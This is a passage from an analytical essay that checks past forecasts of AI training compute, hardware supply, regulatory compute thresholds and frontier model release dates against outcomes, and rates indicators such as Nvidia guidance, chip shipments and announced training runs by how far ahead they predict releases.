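Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, or by November 2027 at the latest. That looks likely if the cost includes buying the hardware, since the hardware for xAI's Colossus had already reached nearly $10 billion with its second phase. If Cotra meant the cost of the run alone, she will probably be wrong. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost 20 times as much as the run itself, and at that ratio even a $10 billion run would take about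 $200 billion of hardware.

After that point, she expected progress to slow because a lab would have to wait for new data centers, chip factories and factory equipment. Erdil expected a similar slowdown, but later. In his median scenario, training runs would reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP in five to ten years, and supply limits would then make further growth increasingly difficult. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year from Grok 3, they would pass 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2027, almost two years before the start of his window, so his forecast already assumed some slowdown. Memory has become scarce, as one would expect from both forecasts, but labs publish too little about their largest runs to show whether the slowdown has started.

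They also disagreed about how much algorithms contributed to progress. Erdil's best guess was that algorithmic progress was worth about one doubling of compute a year, much less than the growth in compute itself. Kokotajlo thought roughly half of all progress came from better algorithms. The later estimates by Ho and colleagues favor Kokotajlo's view.

Of the three forecasts, Kokotajlo's put the least emphasis on chips. He wrote that the main bottleneck over the next five years might well be the labs' conviction and the tedious work of making systems usable, rather than compute. Meta's experience with Llama 4 supports this view, as does the success of reasoning models, which did not have to wait for a larger pre-training run. OpenAI's repeated compute shortages are evidence against it. The forecast period has two years left.

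### The 10²⁶ threshold

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Choosing that threshold required a forecast of how much computation the next generation of models would use, because the government wanted to cover those models without burdening existing ones.

If the largest training run had grown 4.5-fold a year after GPT-4, a model would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of August 2023, before Biden signed the order. The first model that Epoch AI lists above 10²⁶ FLOP is Grok 3, although the highest estimate for Gemini Ultra would put it right at that threshold. If xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s at 44% utilization from early September 2024, the run would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP around the beginning of October, about 13 months later than the trend implied. When xAI finished pre-training on 3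 January 2025, the run was only about four months behind the trend.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four weeks before xAI released Grok 3. The order also covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, a speed that about 50,000 H100s can reach using 8-bit numbers. Colossus was twice that size when it became fully operational, five months before Grok 3's release.

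### Dates for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two crude rules would have come close to predicting that date. The first uses the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Adding 33 months to GPT-4's release gives December 2025. The second uses the 34 months between the first A100 shipments and GPT-4's release. Adding 34 months to October 2022, when Nvidia was shipping the H100, gives August 2025.

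The second result is a coincidence. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 didn't depend on a long build-up of H100s for one very large training run. Other models trained on H100s came out 13, 21 and 28 months after the chip, and a forecaster who used the shortest of those lags would have expected GPT-5 in November 2023.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, ran questions on GPT-5, but the answers depended on which model OpenAI chose to give that name, which was hard to forecast. OpenAI could have used it for GPT-4.5 or o3. Metaculus forecasts of capability have had other problems. In November 2023, according to *2023 in AI predictions*, the physicist Max Tegmark noted that the site's estimate of the time until "weak AGI" had fallen from 20 years to 3 in 18 months. That estimate pointed to late 2026, but by July 2026 the site's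 median was August 2028.

In *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, a 2024 LessWrong discussion, one writer used hardware and rivalry to predict the order of releases. The writer thought OpenAI had a slight lead, so GPT-5 would probably come out a couple of weeks to six months before Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2 Ultra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eleven weeks before GPT-5, and Google never released a Gemini 2 Ultra. The writer also expected that companies outside the top three would not have enough hardware for the next level in 2024, but xAI had all 100,000 of its H100s running by early September.

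### Counting large models to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used computing supply to forecast how many models will exceed legal thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US export rule from the last days of the Biden administration used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

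| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning first assume that the world's use of AI compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the first given three times the weight of the second. They then assign 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release. Finally, they divide this training compute among models of different sizes.

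The last step of the forecast relies on a pattern from 2017 to 2023. Each group of models ten times larger than the last received 8 to 12.6 times as much total compute, so each tenfold range of size contained roughly the same number of models. As the largest run grows, more of these ranges lie above a fixed threshold, so the number of models above it rises faster each year. The number within a factor of ten of the largest run hardly changes, with a median of 14 to 16 a year.

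The growth assumption has held up well. The world's stock of running AI chips grew 3.4-fold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, and OpenAI's computing power grew 4.1-fold. The assumed share of compute for training looks too high because labs also use so much for experiments and serving users, so the forecast counts are probably too high as well.

If the counts grow steadily from their April 2025 levels to the median forecasts, there will be about 66 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 11 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026. Outsiders cannot check these numbers reliably because the developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute. GPT-4.5 was probably one of the two models above 10²⁶ in the original count, but estimates of its compute now fall on both sides of that threshold, so reclassifying it could halve that count. Compute thresholds can also miss capable models such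 as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which is below both.

### The scores

| Forecast | Basis | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| porby, September 2022: computing power sold rises 20-fold in three years | Trend | About 30-fold | Too low |
| Anthropic, April 2023: a model ten times more capable than the best | Chips | Claude 3 Opus took the lead in March 2024 | Cannot be scored |
| Anthropic, April 2023: nobody catches the leaders of 2025–26 | Rivalry | The lead still changes often | Wrong so far |
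| Financial Times, August 2023: 500,000 H100s in 2023, 1.5–2 million in 2024 | Chips | 889,000 and 2.67 million | Too low |
| Patel and Nishball, August 2023: over 3.5 million H100s by the end of 2024 | Chips | 3.6 million | Right |
| Patel and Nishball: Google at 5 times GPT-4 by the end of 2023 | Chips | 2.4 to 4.8 times | Probably too high |
| Patel and Nishball: path to 20 times by the end of 2024 | Chips | Capacity plausible, no such model known | Wrong for models |
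| Suleyman, September 2023: Inflection at 100 times the frontier in 18 months | Chips | 0.4 times GPT-4 | Wrong |
| Suleyman, September 2023: 1,000 times in three years | Trend | Beyond any lab's likely fleet | Almost certainly wrong |
| Metaculus, November 2023: weak AGI in three years | Trend | Median moved to August 2028 | Too early |
| Cotra, November 2023: runs costing tens of billions by 2026–27 | Trend | Likely for hardware, unlikely for the run alone | Open |
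| Erdil, November 2023: 10²⁸–10³⁰ FLOP by 2028–33 | Trend and chips | Trend would reach 10²⁸ in 2027 | Open |
| Latent Space, late 2023: over 3 million GPUs in 2024 | Chips | 2.67 million | Slightly high |
| LessWrong discussion, 2024: GPT-5 before Claude 4 Opus | Chips and rivalry | Claude came eleven weeks earlier | Wrong |
| Kumar and Manning, April 2025: 103–306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 | Chips | Growth assumption holds, count unverifiable | Open |

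The list is not a random sample. People remember bold forecasts, and several of these came from executives who were raising money.

### Comparing the indicators

The lead times in the next table run from when the information becomes public to the release of a model it helps predict. They are based on the lags in the training-run records.

| Indicator | Lead time | What it predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
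| Packaging capacity | About two years | Ceiling on the world's compute | Hit: TSMC expected relief in about 18 months, and H100 prices fell within 12 |
| Nvidia's guidance | 10–16 months | Ceiling, measured in dollars | Hit: the jump announced in May 2023 |
| Shipments | 7–13 months | Ceiling on the world's compute, and on a lab's if the buyer is known | Miss: Meta's H100s did not make Llama 4 a leader |
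| Announced clusters and power | 5–10 months for a fast builder, up to two years or more otherwise | Which labs can attempt a very large run | Miss: Inflection's cluster |
| Reported training starts | 7–9 months | Approximate date | Miss: Llama 4 Behemoth |
| Rivals' launch dates | Days to about four months | Small shifts in a date | Hit: OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days after Gemini 3 |

Nvidia's guidance gave the first clear public sign of the boom. On 24 May 2023 the company forecast revenue of $11.0 billion for the quarter ending in July, about 50% more than analysts expected, and its actual revenue was $13.5 billion. Its longer-term forecasts have also been good. On its November 2025 earnings call, as quoted by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, Nvidia said it had "visibility" of $500 billion in revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips for 2025 and 2026 combined. Its total data-center revenue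 for those two years, including older chips, will probably be $550–600 billion.

But Nvidia's figures leave out a growing part of the frontier. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) ranked Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 as the two best models in the world. Both were trained and served mainly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a forecaster who watched only Nvidia in autumn 2025 would have missed most of the hardware behind them.

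Not all new chips go into training, either. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, told staff in November 2025 that the company had to double its serving capacity every six months, according to Fortune (2025). That is fourfold growth a year. The computing power that chip makers sell has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and more slowly since 2024. More efficient software can make up some of the difference, but serving users could still take up much of the computing power Google adds.

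Unlike shipment totals, cluster announcements identify the lab that will use the chips. They also show how long it takes for a new chip to be used in the largest systems. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, notes that Nvidia's GB200 racks came out in 2024 but that companies built gigawatt-scale systems with them only in 2026. He expects a similar delay for the Rubin Ultra racks due in 2027, with too few running until late 2028 or even 2029. He also expected Google's newest TPUs to allow flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of 2026, and suggested Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5 as candidates. Opus 5 was out by late July, but Anthropic has not published its size, so the part of the forecast that depended on chips remains untested.

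Of these indicators, reports that a lab has started training are the best for predicting release dates. Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was in training and launched it seven months later. Musk said in July 2024 that Colossus had started training and that xAI would have the world's most powerful AI by December. Grok 3 came out seven months after that training started, seven weeks after the end of December. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The wait was nine months if that model was GPT-4.5 and more than 14 months if it was GPT-5. The start of a training run therefore helps predict a release date only if the forecaster knows which model the run will produce and the lab releases that model.

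A rival's launch mostly changes the release dates of models that are nearly finished, so its effect is small and comes soon after the launch. Launches don't help much in predicting when a competitor will catch up. After GPT-4's launch, every large lab had a reason to hurry, but almost a year passed before one of them took the lead.

Suppose a forecaster uses chip supply to estimate the size of a lab's largest training run. Assume the forecast of world supply is typically off by 30%, the estimate of the lab's share by a factor of 1.5, and the guess at how much of its fleet the lab will use for one run by a factor of 2.5. If these errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about 2.8. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, this equals misjudging the date of a run of a given size by about eight months in either direction. Most of the error comes from guessing how the lab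 will use its chips, so better shipment data would hardly reduce it.
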